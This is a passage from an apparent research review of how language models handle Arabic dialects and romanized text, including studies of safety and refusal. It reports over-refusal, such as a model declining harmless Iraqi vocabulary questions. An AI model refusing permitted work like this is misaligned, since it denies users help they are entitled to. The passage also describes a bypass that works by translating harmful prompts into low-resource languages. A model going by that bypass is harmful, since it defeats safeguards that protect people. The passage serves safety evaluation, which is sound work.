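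### Why models reply in MSA

Robinson and colleagues suspected that models favour MSA because of post-training, the later training on sample requests and good responses. These examples tend to be formal, so the Arabic ones are mostly in MSA. Command R and Command R+ did match the user's dialect better before post-training than after it, but the earlier versions followed instructions poorly. Llama 3.1 was among the best models both before and after, so post-training can push a model towards MSA but doesn't always do so. Adding five example exchanges to the prompt improved Command R+'s scores in all the dialects and types of text tested, which is further evidence that the model had the ability but wasn't using it.

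Spelling could also contribute to models' use of MSA. Suppose a model assigns a total probability of 60% to the Egyptian word for "now", split equally among three spellings, and 40% to the MSA word, which has only one. Each Egyptian spelling gets 20%, so the model will write the MSA word if it always picks the most probable option. *Does Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) Dominate Arabic Dialects in LLMs?* (Sallouh, Popovič and Färber, 2026) lists MSA's standardized spelling and its large share of the training data among the possible causes, but does not test either.

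They did test a different explanation, that models convert dialect into something like MSA internally and then reply in it. They gave models the same travel phrases in MSA and the dialects of 25 cities, recorded the vectors for each token at every layer, and estimated the probability that each vector belonged to each of the 26 varieties. If models did this, vectors from Egyptian or Moroccan sentences would resemble MSA ones in at least some layers, and MSA would receive more than an equal share of the probability (1/26, or about 0.038). But the scores for all varieties stayed close to 0.038 throughout.

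The varieties overlapped heavily. When the researchers clustered the vectors, the clusters matched the varieties only loosely, with an average score of about 0.1 in one model and 0.2 in another on a scale from 0 to 1. A simple classifier could still identify the dialect more often than chance, so the vectors did contain some information about it.

A second measure, which compares each token with the token at the same position in the other varieties, is less convincing because word order differs between varieties. Egyptian, for instance, puts "what" after the verb. Comparing different words adds noise, which could hide a moderate pull towards MSA.

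Elshabrawy, Kaing and colleagues (2025), in *When Alignment Hurts*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that models write dialect poorly when its representation is too entangled with that of MSA. To test this, they changed the representation during training:

1. They trained a classifier to distinguish MSA from dialects using the model's vectors.
2. From the classifier's weights, they calculated the directions in which MSA differs from the dialects. Together these form the MSA subspace.
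3. They trained the model to rewrite sentences from MSA into dialect and back, with a penalty for the part of each vector that lies in this subspace.
4. They retrained the classifier at intervals, because the subspace moves as the model changes.

The quantity that training minimizes is

L = L_LM + 0.01 × E[‖HP‖],

where L_LM is the usual loss for predicting text, H stands for the model's vectors, P projects them onto the MSA subspace, and E is the average. Compared with ordinary training on the same task, the penalty improved dialect output by an average of 2.0 points on chrF++, which measures how many short sequences of characters and words a text shares with a reference translation. Cairo gained the most, 4.9 points. Tunis and Beirut, which were already among the furthest from MSA inside the model, gained the least. MSA output got worse.

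This is stronger evidence of causation than a correlation, but it doesn't establish that the model had been routing dialect through MSA. The penalty suppresses the information that marks a text as MSA, which could make MSA words less likely in the output however the model processes its input. Some of the gain might also come from adding any penalty to training, a possibility that a comparison with a random subspace of the same size could rule out.

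The two studies are therefore compatible. Sallouh and colleagues measured how models read dialect and found that the varieties are close together, with none at the centre. Elshabrawy and colleagues changed how a model writes dialect and found that moving it away from MSA helped. If MSA and Egyptian are close together inside a model, a slight preference for common words at the last step could be enough to produce MSA, even if MSA is not a hub. Closeness to MSA is not always harmful, however. Among the four models that Elshabrawy and colleagues compared, those with greater alignment with MSA in the early and middle layers, measured by cosine similarity, tended to produce better dialect, perhaps because they can apply what they have learned from MSA.

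Neither study provides much evidence about today's chatbots. Elshabrawy and colleagues tested their penalty on only one model, Gemma 3 1B, which is tiny by current standards. Sallouh and colleagues relied mainly on BLOOM and mGPT, two models from 2022, and tested three others, none larger than 8 billion parameters, on just 100 sentences per variety. Both teams used short travel phrases from the same collection. Elshabrawy and colleagues found that the dialects in this collection need more tokens per word than MSA, the reverse of what Alakeel and colleagues found for Egyptian telephone calls.

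More importantly, neither team studied the behaviour in question, a chatbot answering a dialect message in MSA. Researchers could do so by recording a model's vectors while it writes its replies, then comparing the vectors for prompts it answers in dialect with those for prompts it answers in MSA. Running the same test before and after post-training would show whether post-training changes how the model represents dialect or only which words it produces.

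## Refusal and unsafe answers across Arabic dialects

Models that answer exam questions almost as well in dialect as in MSA may still refuse harmful requests less reliably in dialect. The largest test with paired prompts is SalamahBench. Its September 2026 version contains 8,270 harmful prompts, each in MSA and in Egyptian, Lebanese, Moroccan, Saudi and Syrian, for a total of 49,620.

### How SalamahBench compares varieties

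Abdelnasser and colleagues combined nine existing safety datasets and converted every prompt to MSA. Few prompts were about defamation, so they added 100 more with help from GPT-5.6. After two judge models screened the prompts for harm, human reviewers cut 10,754 candidates to 8,270. Of these, 4,767 belong to eleven named categories, such as hate, privacy and violent crimes, and 3,503 fit none of them.

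Gemini 3.5 Flash then translated each prompt into the five dialects, criticized its own drafts and revised them. It refused to translate 157 prompts at first. The researchers retried these, using a second model where necessary, and only two remained unresolved. Dropping the 157 would have made the test easier, since a translator is most likely to refuse the most harmful prompts. A native-speaker check of 120 Egyptian translations gave average scores of 4.98 out of 5 for preserving the harmful intent and 4.59 for sounding like real Egyptian. The other four dialects have not yet had such a check.

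A judge model, Qwen3Guard, labels each response as safe, controversial or unsafe, and the main results count controversial responses as unsafe. Let U(c, d) be a model's unsafe-response rate for category c in variety d. The researchers average the eleven named categories, giving each the same weight:

M(d) = [U(1, d) + U(2, d) + … + U(11, d)] / 11

Dialect Shift is the change in this average from MSA to a dialect:

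DS(d) = M(d) − M(MSA)

Category-Specific Dialect Deviation (CSDD) measures how far the change in one category departs from that shift:

CSDD(c, d) = [U(c, d) − U(c, MSA)] − DS(d)

In the intellectual property category, which includes requests for the full text of copyrighted books, ALLaM 2's unsafe-response rate, for example, is 22.9% in MSA and 40.4% in Moroccan, a rise of 17.5 points. The model's Dialect Shift for Moroccan is +0.9 points, so the deviation is 17.5 − 0.9 = +16.6 points.

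The eleven deviations for a dialect add up to zero, so a negative value doesn't mean the dialect made the model safer. Karnak 1's unsafe-response rate for hate is higher in Lebanese (7.8%) than in MSA (7.2%), but the deviation is −4.4 points because the rate rose by an average of 5.1 points across categories.

### Results for four models

The table gives M(d) for three Arabic-centred models with 7, 27 and 41 billion parameters. The last column is the mean Dialect Shift over the five dialects, with its 95% confidence interval:

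| Model | MSA | Saudi | Moroccan | Syrian | Lebanese | Egyptian | Mean shift in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 2 | 7.4% | 6.2% | 8.3% | 6.6% | 6.4% | 5.8% | −0.8 (−1.7 to +0.1) |
| Fanar 2 | 11.4% | 12.9% | 12.5% | 12.7% | 13.6% | 12.9% | +1.5 (+0.4 to +2.6) |
| Karnak 1 | 21.5% | 24.1% | 25.9% | 25.7% | 26.6% | 24.8% | +3.9 (+2.7 to +5.1) |

Karnak 1 is less safe in every dialect than in MSA, and all five increases remain significant after correction for multiple tests. Fanar 2's increases remain significant only in Saudi and Lebanese. ALLaM 2's mean shift is not distinguishable from zero, although its decreases in Saudi and Egyptian are individually significant. The choice of model matters far more than the choice of dialect. Even in MSA, Karnak 1's average is 2.6 times as high as ALLaM 2's in Moroccan, ALLaM 2's worst variety.

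For the same category of request, switching from MSA to dialect can raise one model's unsafe-response rate and lower another's. For requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Karnak 1's rate rises from 42.9% in MSA to 50.2–59.3% in the dialects. ALLaM 2's falls from 19.5% to 7.4–14.3%, and without this category its mean shift would be about zero. ALLaM 2 may refuse these requests more often in dialect, or it may understand them less well and so give less useful answers. The second explanation is plausible because an ALLaM model of the same size did little better than guessing at choosing replies to dialogues in dialect. The published refusal counts for these three models combine all six varieties, so they can't show whether ALLaM 2 refuses more often in dialect.

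Abdelnasser and colleagues also tested Qwen 3.8 27B, a general multilingual model. Its average unsafe-response rate over the eleven categories is 1.3% in MSA and 3.4–5.9% in the dialects, a Dialect Shift of 2.0 to 4.6 points. Its rate for intellectual property rises from 3.0% to 17.5–33.1%. The eleven categories have equal weight, so this rise of 14.5 to 30.1 points adds 1.3 to 2.7 points to the average.

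Intellectual property has a mean deviation (CSDD) of +19.2 points, which is its mean rise minus the mean Dialect Shift. The smallest Dialect Shift among the five dialects is 2.0 points and the largest is 4.6, so the mean must lie between 2.5 and 4.1 points. Intellectual property therefore rose by 22 to 23 points on average and accounted for about 2 points of the mean shift, which is between 52% and 78% of it.

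The change involves few prompts. Qwen answered about 5 of the category's 166 prompts unsafely in MSA and 29 to 55 in dialect, depending on the dialect. Weighting the categories equally makes these 166 prompts count as much as the 1,046 about hate. If every prompt has the same weight instead, Qwen's unsafe-response rate rises from 1.4% in MSA to 2.5–3.6% in the dialects. The size of the rise also depends on the judge model.

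Qwen's Dialect Shift therefore mostly reflects copyright and similar requests, and it provides little evidence about more dangerous ones. The rate for defamation also rose sharply in Moroccan, from 1.7% to 12.1%, but the rate for privacy stayed between 0.2% and 0.5% in the dialects. An evaluator could not tell from the average alone which of these protections had weakened.

### Changes that cancel out

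Flips in opposite directions cancel out in Dialect Shift, but the paper's appendix lists the discordant pairs for each category. Added up over the eleven categories, they give these totals for MSA and Moroccan:

| Model | Unsafe only in Moroccan | Unsafe only in MSA | Pairs with different verdicts | Net change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 2 | 182 | 186 | 7.7% | −0.1 |
| Fanar 2 | 254 | 191 | 9.3% | +1.3 |
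| Karnak 1 | 510 | 293 | 16.8% | +4.6 |

The net changes differ from the Dialect Shifts because they weight every prompt equally. ALLaM 2's verdicts differ on 368 of its 4,767 pairs, although its average rate barely changes. Karnak 1's verdicts differ on about one pair in six. So even where a dialect raises the average rate of unsafe answers, it also turns many unsafe answers into safe ones.

Not all of these differences are due to the dialect. The researchers set the randomness in the models' responses to zero, but the judge makes mistakes, and rewording a prompt within MSA might also flip some decisions. Testing a paraphrase of each prompt in MSA would show how many decisions flip from rewording alone.

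The models nearly always replied in MSA, whatever variety the prompt was in. Annotators labelled the variety of 1,440 replies from ALLaM 2, Fanar 2 and Karnak 1, with 240 replies for each variety of prompt. Of these, 1,418 (98.5%) were in MSA. Of the 22 exceptions, 15 were in Moroccan Arabic, and 13 of those came from ALLaM 2.

SalamahBench therefore measures how these models answer in MSA when prompted in dialect. Any trouble the judge has with dialect can't explain much of the three models' shifts, because the judge rarely had to read dialect. But the results are weak evidence of how models behave when they reply in dialect, as GPT-5 can on request. Writing informally might make a model more or less likely to help with a harmful request.

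### Prompts written by native speakers

Dialect prompts translated from MSA by a model may differ from what people would write. In *ArabicDialectSafety*, Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues (2026) had native speakers write 24,051 prompts in MSA and in Syrian, Egyptian, Algerian, Palestinian and Moroccan Arabic. Most are harmful, and the harmless ones serve for comparison. The researchers then sent 500 prompts from their test set to seven models and had GPT-5.2 judge the responses.

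GPT-4o-mini gave the most unsafe answers, 23 out of 500 (4.6%). Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash each gave 10 (2.0%), Claude 3 Haiku gave 8 (1.6%), Fanar 2 gave 5 (1.0%), Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 3 (0.6%) and Qwen3.6-plus gave 1 (0.2%). The true rates are probably somewhat higher, because the judge tended to miss unsafe answers.

These low rates are reassuring about the models overall, but they don't show how the models respond to dialect. The paper reports only totals, and nearly half of the test set is in MSA. If the 500 prompts had the same mix, about 242 were in MSA, 49 in Moroccan and 20 in Algerian. A model with a true unsafe-response rate of almost 14% in Algerian would still answer all 20 Algerian prompts safely about 5% of the time. The prompts are also not matched one to one across varieties, so even a breakdown by dialect would mix the effect of dialect with differences in what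 people asked.

SalamahBench, by contrast, holds the request constant within each pair, so a change in a model's response can be attributed to the wording. But the wording comes from a single translation model, and people have checked only the Egyptian translations. Translations that stay too close to MSA would make the dialects look safer or more dangerous than they are, depending on how a model reacts to real dialect. Absolute rates from the two studies aren't comparable, because SalamahBench uses a different judge and includes many prompts designed to get around safety training. Fanar 2's unsafe-response rate across all six varieties of SalamahBench is 9.2%, or 4.2% without the controversial answers, compared with 1.0% in the other study.

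Zaghouani and colleagues do report results by dialect for a classifier, a program that labels prompts rather than answering them. Developers can use such a program to block harmful requests before they reach a chatbot. The researchers trained MARBERTv2, a language model that had already learned from about a billion Arabic tweets, to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones and to name the type of harm. The table gives its F1 scores, along with counts from the full dataset:

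| Variety | Prompts | Topics of the harmless prompts | F1, harmful or harmless | F1, type of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSA | 11,619 | self-harm, harming others, harassment | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Syrian | 5,190 | the same, plus adult content | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Moroccan | 2,393 | self-harm, harming others, harassment | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Egyptian | 2,264 | adult content | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Palestinian | 1,601 | adult content | 0.97 | 0.84 |
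| Algerian | 984 | adult content | 0.95 | 0.80 |

Moroccan has the lowest scores on both tasks, even though three other dialects have fewer prompts. Zaghouani and colleagues attribute this to a lack of North African text in the pretraining data of models like MARBERTv2, rather than to a shortage of Moroccan training examples.

The third column weakens this argument. In Palestinian and Algerian, all the prompts about adult content are harmless and all the others are harmful, so the classifier can get every prompt right by recognizing the topic. In Moroccan it has to distinguish, for example, a harmful question about self-harm from a harmless one. MSA and Syrian pose the same difficulty, but MSA has about five times as many prompts as Moroccan, and Syrian has about twice as many. A shortage of Moroccan safety examples could therefore still explain much of the gap. The low score for naming the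 type of harm may also exaggerate the difference, since the classifier's plain accuracy on that task was 81% for both Moroccan and Algerian.

### Harmless questions

SalamahBench contains no harmless prompts, so a model can score well on it by refusing too much. Zbib and colleagues measured refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts, and found that five Arabic-capable models started with quite different balances between the two. Changing the dialect can also disrupt this balance within a single model.

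The clearest example comes from Iraq. Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026), in *Mizan*, tested 27 systems on questions that Iraqis wrote for the test. Fifty of these are multiple-choice questions about Iraqi Arabic, such as what *hassa* ("now") means in an ordinary sentence. Claude Fable 5 refused six of the 50 as violations of its usage policy, while the other 26 systems refused none. It refused nothing in MSA. The testing software retries temporary technical faults, and these refusals persisted, so they were not faults of that kind.

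Six refusals out of 50 is a benign refusal rate of 12%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 24%. The comparison with MSA is only weak evidence because the MSA part of the test has just 20 comprehension questions, which are not translations of the Iraqi ones. A model with a true refusal rate of 12% would answer all 20 about 8% of the time. Even so, a model should never refuse to explain an everyday word. It may do so because the word resembles something harmful in another variety. For example, *ʿāfiya* can mean "health" or "fire". Iraqi and MSA have many false friends. For instance, *hwāya* means "many" in Iraqi, while the similar MSA word *hiwāya* means "hobby".

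Refusals of harmless prompts can also disappear when the language changes. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts about social groups in English and none in Swahili. About 62% of the refusals concerned race or ethnicity. Gemini correctly refused none in either language. This suggests that GPT-5.2 was reacting to particular English words rather than to the meaning of the prompts.

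*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) reports a similar result for varieties of English, though it needs careful reading. Haq and Saldías asked Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL-8B to respond to the openings of 2,219 Wikipedia sentences on gender, race, religion and politics. They gave the instruction in standard American English, African American English or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. In other versions, the user wrote in standard English and stated an identity, such as being a Black man. Stating an identity increased refusals, while the dialect instructions reduced them almost to zero.

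Haq and Saldías call this a "dialect jailbreak", but they did not test harmful requests. One of their prompts begins "Criticism of anarchism mainly focuses on claims of", which a model has no reason to refuse to complete. Fewer refusals of such prompts are an improvement, though the researchers also found that answers to dialect instructions were more negative in tone. The instructions also differed in more than dialect, since both dialect versions say that the user needs help and the plain standard version doesn't. The Wikipedia text itself was never in dialect. The study therefore gives no reason to expect that an Arabic dialect will make models comply with harmful requests.

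### Why safety training may carry over unevenly

A model may give an unsafe answer to a harmful request in dialect because it doesn't detect the harm. It may also detect the harm but still not refuse, if safety training has linked refusal mainly to English or MSA wording. A shortage of training data in the dialect could cause either failure.

*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, lists uneven language coverage in the original training text among the main causes of weak safety outside English. It also points to a lack of judgments by native speakers about which responses are better. In an early study cited in the review, Yong and colleagues (2023) got past GPT-4's safety training 79% of the time by translating harmful prompts into languages with little training text, compared with less than 15% for languages with plenty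 of text. The shifts in SalamahBench are far smaller, as one would expect if models apply much of what they have learned from MSA to the dialects.

In *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026), safety training in high-resource languages alone consistently worked less well in other languages than training that included them. Even so, training in high-resource languages alone reduced Gemma 2 9B's unsafe-response rates in the other languages to 1.2% and 3.9% on two benchmarks, so most of the protection carried over. Training a model on a new language can also weaken its safety, even when the new text is harmless, according to a 2025 study by Upadhayay and Behzadan that Lemofouet and colleagues describe. Developers who adapt an existing model to Arabic, as QCRI did with Fanar 2, run the same risk.

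A lack of dialect text can't fully explain the SalamahBench results. It should affect Moroccan the most, since Moroccan is the furthest of the dialects from MSA. Yet Fanar 2 and Karnak 1 have their highest rates in Lebanese, and Fanar 2's smallest increase is in Moroccan, though the differences between dialects are mostly within the margin of error. A general failure to understand dialect should also affect answers about all kinds of harm, but Qwen's answers got much worse on intellectual property and hardly any worse on privacy. Perhaps its safety training contained fewer or less varied examples about copyright, so what it learned depended more on the wording.

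Several studies have looked for the cause inside models. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, tested four African languages, but not Arabic, in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They took the average internal vector for harmful English prompts and subtracted the average for harmless ones. The result, r(en), points in the direction associated with refusal in English. They calculated the corresponding difference r(ℓ) for each language ℓ and measured how much of the English direction it contains:

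retained share = [r(en) · r(ℓ)] / [r(en) · r(en)]

The dot is the dot product, which is large when two vectors point the same way and zero when they are at right angles. A language that used the English direction in full would score 100%. Hausa, Twi and Amharic scored below 10% in every model, and often below zero. Swahili reached 27% in Llama but was negative in Mistral and Qwen.

Oppong and colleagues suggest that the models represent the harmful meaning without passing it on to the mechanism that produces refusals. Their evidence is that literal translations and culturally adapted versions of the same harmful prompts gave nearly identical directions, with cosine similarities of at least 0.95. But both directions were calculated by subtracting the same average for harmless prompts, which makes them more alike regardless of what the model represents. A model that represented only the topic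 of the prompts could give the same result. The researchers also didn't analyse the models' responses, so the study doesn't show that a low retained share leads to unsafe answers.

Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, included Arabic among eight languages, but not its dialects. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal vectors into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each layer and language, they found the five features most associated with harmful responses and the five most associated with the language. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, the two sets pointed in the most similar directions in the late layers, where the signals for harmful and harmless responses were strongest. In Gemma 2 9B, their directions had little similarity in those layers. The features associated with harmful responses in English were the least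 similar to those in the other languages, although most safety training is in English.

They then suppressed the harm features for Hindi, which made all three models safer. Gemma still answered in Hindi, but Llama and Qwen wrote much less of their output in it. Strengthening the harm features in Gemma with Arabic prompts raised the share of harmful responses by 4.1 points and hardly changed the output language. This shows that the features affect behaviour and that some models do not keep safety separate from language. If the same is true of dialects, safety training in MSA would only partly carry over to them. But the experiments changed only five features at a time, and there is contrary evidence. Upadhyaya and Sikdar cite a study by Xinpeng Wang and colleagues (2026), which found that a refusal direction taken from English also works in other languages.

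Researchers have mapped how models represent Arabic dialects, but not how they represent harm in those dialects. Sallouh and colleagues found that the dialects overlap more than distinct languages do, and this overlap should make it easier for safety training to carry over from one dialect to another. *Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages?* (2026) compared ten dialects in earlier versions of ALLaM and Fanar and in Jais 2. At the layer examined, the dialects of Rabat and Tunis were far from those of the Gulf, with Levantine dialects in between, and ALLaM placed the dialects closer together than the other two models did. This fits with the SalamahBench results, where ALLaM 2 showed no clear shift, but the two findings come from different versions of the model, and one match could easily be a coincidence.

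How well a model understands offensive language and how often it withholds it can also vary independently. *Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning* (Habib, Habib and colleagues, 2026) asked five models to explain insults in Bangla and their English equivalents. The models explained 89.1% of the Bangla insults and 97.0% of the English ones correctly, but repeated the insult in 92.8% of their answers in both languages. When they were asked for step-by-step reasoning, correct explanations of the Bangla insults rose to 94.7%, and repetition rose to 96.2%. This suggests that better comprehension of a dialect won't automatically make a model more careful in it, although repeating a word to explain it is usually harmless and isn't a failure to refuse a dangerous request.

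Researchers could test why a model refuses some prompts in MSA but answers them unsafely in dialect. In a separate conversation, they would ask the model to restate each dialect prompt in MSA and say whether it is harmful. A wrong restatement would suggest that the model had not understood the dialect. If the model restated the prompt correctly but called it harmless, it would have understood the words but missed the danger. If it restated the prompt correctly and called it harmful, it would have recognized the danger but failed to act on it by refusing. In that last case, safety examples in the dialect would probably help more than additional dialect text in the original training.

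## Arabic in Latin letters and mixed scripts

People rarely write MSA in Latin letters, so a message in Arabizi is usually in dialect and differs from an MSA message in both wording and script.

Arabizi is a form of romanization, which means writing a language in Latin letters when it normally uses another script. People romanize by ear, whereas transliteration by rule gives each letter a fixed symbol. Code-mixing concerns languages rather than letters. Here is "I have a meeting tomorrow" in Egyptian:

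| Form | As typed |
|---|---|
| Arabic script | عندي اجتماع بكرة |
| Transliteration by rule | Endy AjtmAE bkrp |
| Arabizi | 3andi egtema3 bokra |
| Arabizi mixed with English | 3andi meeting bokra |
| Two languages in two scripts | عندي meeting بكرة |

If a model interprets the first version correctly but not the fourth, the cause could be the script, the spelling or the switch of language. The English word might even help, since most models perform best in English.

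### Who writes Arabizi, and how they spell it

Arabizi spread when phones did not properly support Arabic script, and language technologists have often treated it as a passing habit. In *Romanized Arabic Across Dialects*, Keleg, Ben Abdallah and colleagues (2026) surveyed 189 Arabic speakers, mostly from Algeria, Egypt, Lebanon, Morocco and Tunisia. More of them had cut down on Arabizi than had taken it up, and ten Egyptians had stopped altogether. But in each of the other four countries, four to six people used it much more than when they began texting. Respondents said that Arabizi is faster to type, that they can mix languages without switching keyboards, and that some Arabs abroad cannot read Arabic script. The researchers recruited largely through social media and academic mailing lists, so the sample is not representative. Their questions were about messages to other people, and it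 remains unknown how many users write to chatbots in Arabizi.

Participants then wrote 210 everyday words in Arabizi, with at least 40 words for each country:

| Country | Different spellings per word | Usual spelling of the *kh* sound | Sound written as 8, when writers use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algeria | 6.6 | kh | *h* |
| Tunisia | 6.2 | 5 or kh | *gh* |
| Egypt | 5.3 | 5 | *gh* |
| Morocco | 5.1 | kh | *h* |
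| Lebanon | 3.8 | kh or 5 | *gh* |

Lebanon's low figure may partly reflect its smaller number of responses per word. Some variation comes from individual habits. Of 25 Egyptian spellings of *qānūn* (law), 13 were *qanoon*, and the rest were *qanon*, *kanoon*, *kanon*, *qanun* and *qanuun*. Pronunciation also affects spelling. The word *raqīq* (thin) is usually *r9i9* in Morocco but *r2i2* in Lebanon, where many speakers replace the *q* with a glottal stop. Longer phrases vary more. Keleg and colleagues cite a 2014 study that found 69 spellings of *in shāʾ Allāh* ("God willing") in Algerian comments.

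Arabizi can both lose and add information. *Matar* may be *maṭar* (rain) or *maṭār* (airport), which Arabic script distinguishes. But the spelling often shows where the writer comes from. Keleg and colleagues took sentences that would be normal in several countries and had people from each country write them in Arabizi. Egyptian, Lebanese and Moroccan judges accepted over 90% of their compatriots' versions as from their own country, and usually recognized foreign ones as foreign. A test with one Arabizi version of each prompt therefore covers the spelling habits of one group of writers at most.

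A tokenizer treats every spelling as a different string. A tokenizer trained mainly on English might split *qanoon* into *qa* and *noon* but *kanon* into *kan* and *on*, so that two spellings of the same word share no tokens. The model also has fewer training examples of each spelling than it would if the word were always spelled the same way.

There is little evidence on how many tokens Arabizi takes. In *The Algorithmic Unconscious*, Boisnard (2026) compared parallel sentences and found that Arabic, in MSA and North African dialects, took between 1.6 times (OpenAI's tokenizer) and nearly four times (Mistral's) as many tokens as English. This comparison doesn't show how many tokens writing Arabic in Latin letters adds or saves.

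### Reading Arabizi

Shang, Abdine and colleagues (2025), in *Nile-Chat*, provide better evidence on why models struggle with Arabizi. They developed models for Egyptian Arabic and tested them, along with 13 others, on five multiple-choice tests in both scripts. The table averages the five scores:

| Model | Arabic letters | Latin letters |
|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 54.0% | 38.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 46.6% | 36.9% |
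| Nile-Chat 4B | 54.6% | 51.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 53.6% | 41.6% |
| Nile-Chat 12B | 59.9% | 53.9% |

Guessing would give 35%. The other 13 models all scored between 37% and 42% on Egyptian Arabic in Latin letters (Arabizi), so models that could handle Egyptian in Arabic script did little better than guessing here.

The Nile-Chat models in the table are versions of Gemma 3 trained further on Egyptian text, about a quarter of it in Latin letters. This training cut the gap between the scripts from about 10 points to 3 in the smaller model and from 12 to 6 in the larger one. Shang and colleagues describe no change to Gemma's tokenizer, so the models apparently learned to read Arabizi without tokens that fit it any better. Too little training on Arabizi therefore explains much of the original gap. But the improvement may not carry over fully to text from real users, because the model Claude converted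 much of the training text into Latin letters. Nile-Chat could have learned Claude's spellings without learning the variety of spellings that people use.

Latin letters also make it harder for a model to apply what it learned from text in Arabic script, as *Can Character-based Language Models Improve Downstream Task Performance* (2021) pointed out. Some developers now train on both scripts. *Jais 2* (2026) describes Egyptian training examples in both, which build on the Nile-Chat data.

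### Medical messages in India

The best evidence on romanized messages from real users comes from India. In *Script Gap*, Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025) worked with a nonprofit that answers questions about pregnancy and newborns on WhatsApp. They took 3,153 messages in English, Hindi, Telugu, Kannada, Marathi, Punjabi and Nepali. Human annotators, and then eight models, labelled each message as an emergency, not an emergency, or too vague to tell.

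Of these messages, 1,774 (56%) were romanized, including 82% of the Hindi and 73% of the Telugu ones. The researchers chose the sample to cover every language, so the share among all the nonprofit's messages may differ. But many people clearly write this way when they need medical help.

The models did worse on romanized messages, by an average of 8.6%. The paper doesn't specify whether this is a relative loss or a difference in percentage points, but its estimate of "nearly 2 million" extra errors works only with percentage points. The nonprofit has reached 41 million people. If 56% of them write in Latin letters, that is about 23 million people, and 8.6% of 23 million is nearly 2 million. A relative loss of 8.6% from a typical score of 78% would be 6.7 points, or about 1.5 million errors.

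The estimate of 2 million is rough because it assumes one message per person and treats a loss in weighted F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms, as an error rate. The average also includes weak models, while the strongest five lost between 1 and 8 points.

Most of the extra errors with romanized text involved messages that weren't emergencies. The four best models labelled harmless messages too vague 12.8% of the time in the languages' own scripts and 25.2% of the time when romanized. The share of emergencies they correctly identified changed less, from 66.8% to 65.4%. A question about what to do in the eighth month of pregnancy, for example, was labelled general advice in Marathi script but too vague in romanized Hindi.

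People might write about different problems in different scripts, so Khullar and colleagues ran two checks. First, they had GPT-4o translate 453 questions from HealthBench, a medical benchmark, into each language in both scripts. Models still scored 5.4 points lower on average on the romanized versions. Second, they had GPT-4o convert the real romanized messages into native script. Qwen3-80B's score on them rose from 70.5% to 78.0%, almost the same as its 78.2% on messages that users had written in native script. Both results suggest that script is the main cause of the lower scores.

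A model may also understand a romanized message and still make the wrong decision. Khullar and colleagues recorded Qwen3-32B's reasoning on the HealthBench questions and used GPT-5.1 to judge whether that reasoning captured the patient's meaning. It did in 91.8% of the model's errors on romanized Hindi and 30.9% of its errors on romanized Telugu. In one case, a patient had stomach pain and a fever three days after colon surgery. The model understood the message in both scripts but judged its urgency differently.

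These percentages don't show that the script caused the wrong decisions, because the model also makes mistakes in English. The researchers therefore compared 1,527 pairs of questions that the model had understood in both scripts. The model scored 74.8% in native script, the same as in English, and 70.9% in romanized text. With romanization, the score fell by 11.2 points for Kannada but rose by 0.8 for Punjabi. Part of the gap between scripts could still come from misunderstanding, since the judge accepted reasoning that missed minor details, which can decide whether a case is urgent.

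Labels for romanized messages were also less stable when Khullar and colleagues varied the randomness setting. Evaluators measuring flips between scripts should therefore repeat the prompts in each script, because repeating only the native version would underestimate how many flips occur by chance.

Converting romanized messages to native script can help, but it has to be selective. When GPT-4o converted every message and then reasoned step by step, the share of emergencies it caught in romanized messages fell from 64.3% to 51.7%. When it did this only for messages it had first called too vague, the share rose to 69.3%. A similar approach might work for Arabizi. *A Two-Way Street* (Mazumder and Anil, 2026), a survey of code-mixing research, cites a 2018 study in which a classifier detected positive and negative opinions in Arabizi almost as well after automatic conversion to Arabic script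 (76% F1) as after conversion by hand (78%). However, judging the tone of a comment is easier than answering a request, where a conversion error such as "airport" for "rain" can change the answer completely.

### Mixing languages

Das, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *Indi-RomCoM*, tested what happens as a message moves away from English. They took 700 test items from seven tasks, including arithmetic and sentiment analysis, and replaced part of the English with Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati or Tamil in Latin letters. The table shows average accuracy at three nominal levels of mixing:

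| Model | English | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.7% | 63.4% | 61.9% | 61.2% |
| Sarvam 30B | 64.2% | 59.8% | 57.3% | 56.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 61.4% | 56.2% | 54.8% | 54.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54.6% | 51.5% | 50.6% | 50.5% |
| Mistral 3B | 37.2% | 24.8% | 22.1% | 19.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 29.5% | 34.7% | 34.0% | 33.8% |

Most of the loss comes between English and the lowest level of mixing. Claude Opus 4.6 loses 5.3 points there, then only 2.2 more by the highest level. Das and colleagues describe the decline as severe, but the three levels are closer together than their names suggest. By the paper's own index of mixing, the average share of replaced words was about 25%, 29% and 36%. The results are therefore weak evidence about messages that are mostly in an Indian language. They also don't separate the effect of mixing from that of romanization, because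 the paper compares the mixed text with English, not with the same text in native script.

The table warrants some caution because three of its models, from different families or generations, have results identical to the last decimal. At least two of those rows must be wrong, so all three are left out above.

Detecting toxic text was among the hardest tasks, and most models scored below 50%. Das and colleagues suggest that models trained on English safety data don't recognize harm in mixed language. But the toxic texts were far more heavily romanized than the rest, with over 80% of their words replaced at every level, so the models may have understood less of them. Failing to label a text as toxic also doesn't show that a model would agree to a harmful request.

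### Refusal in Arabizi

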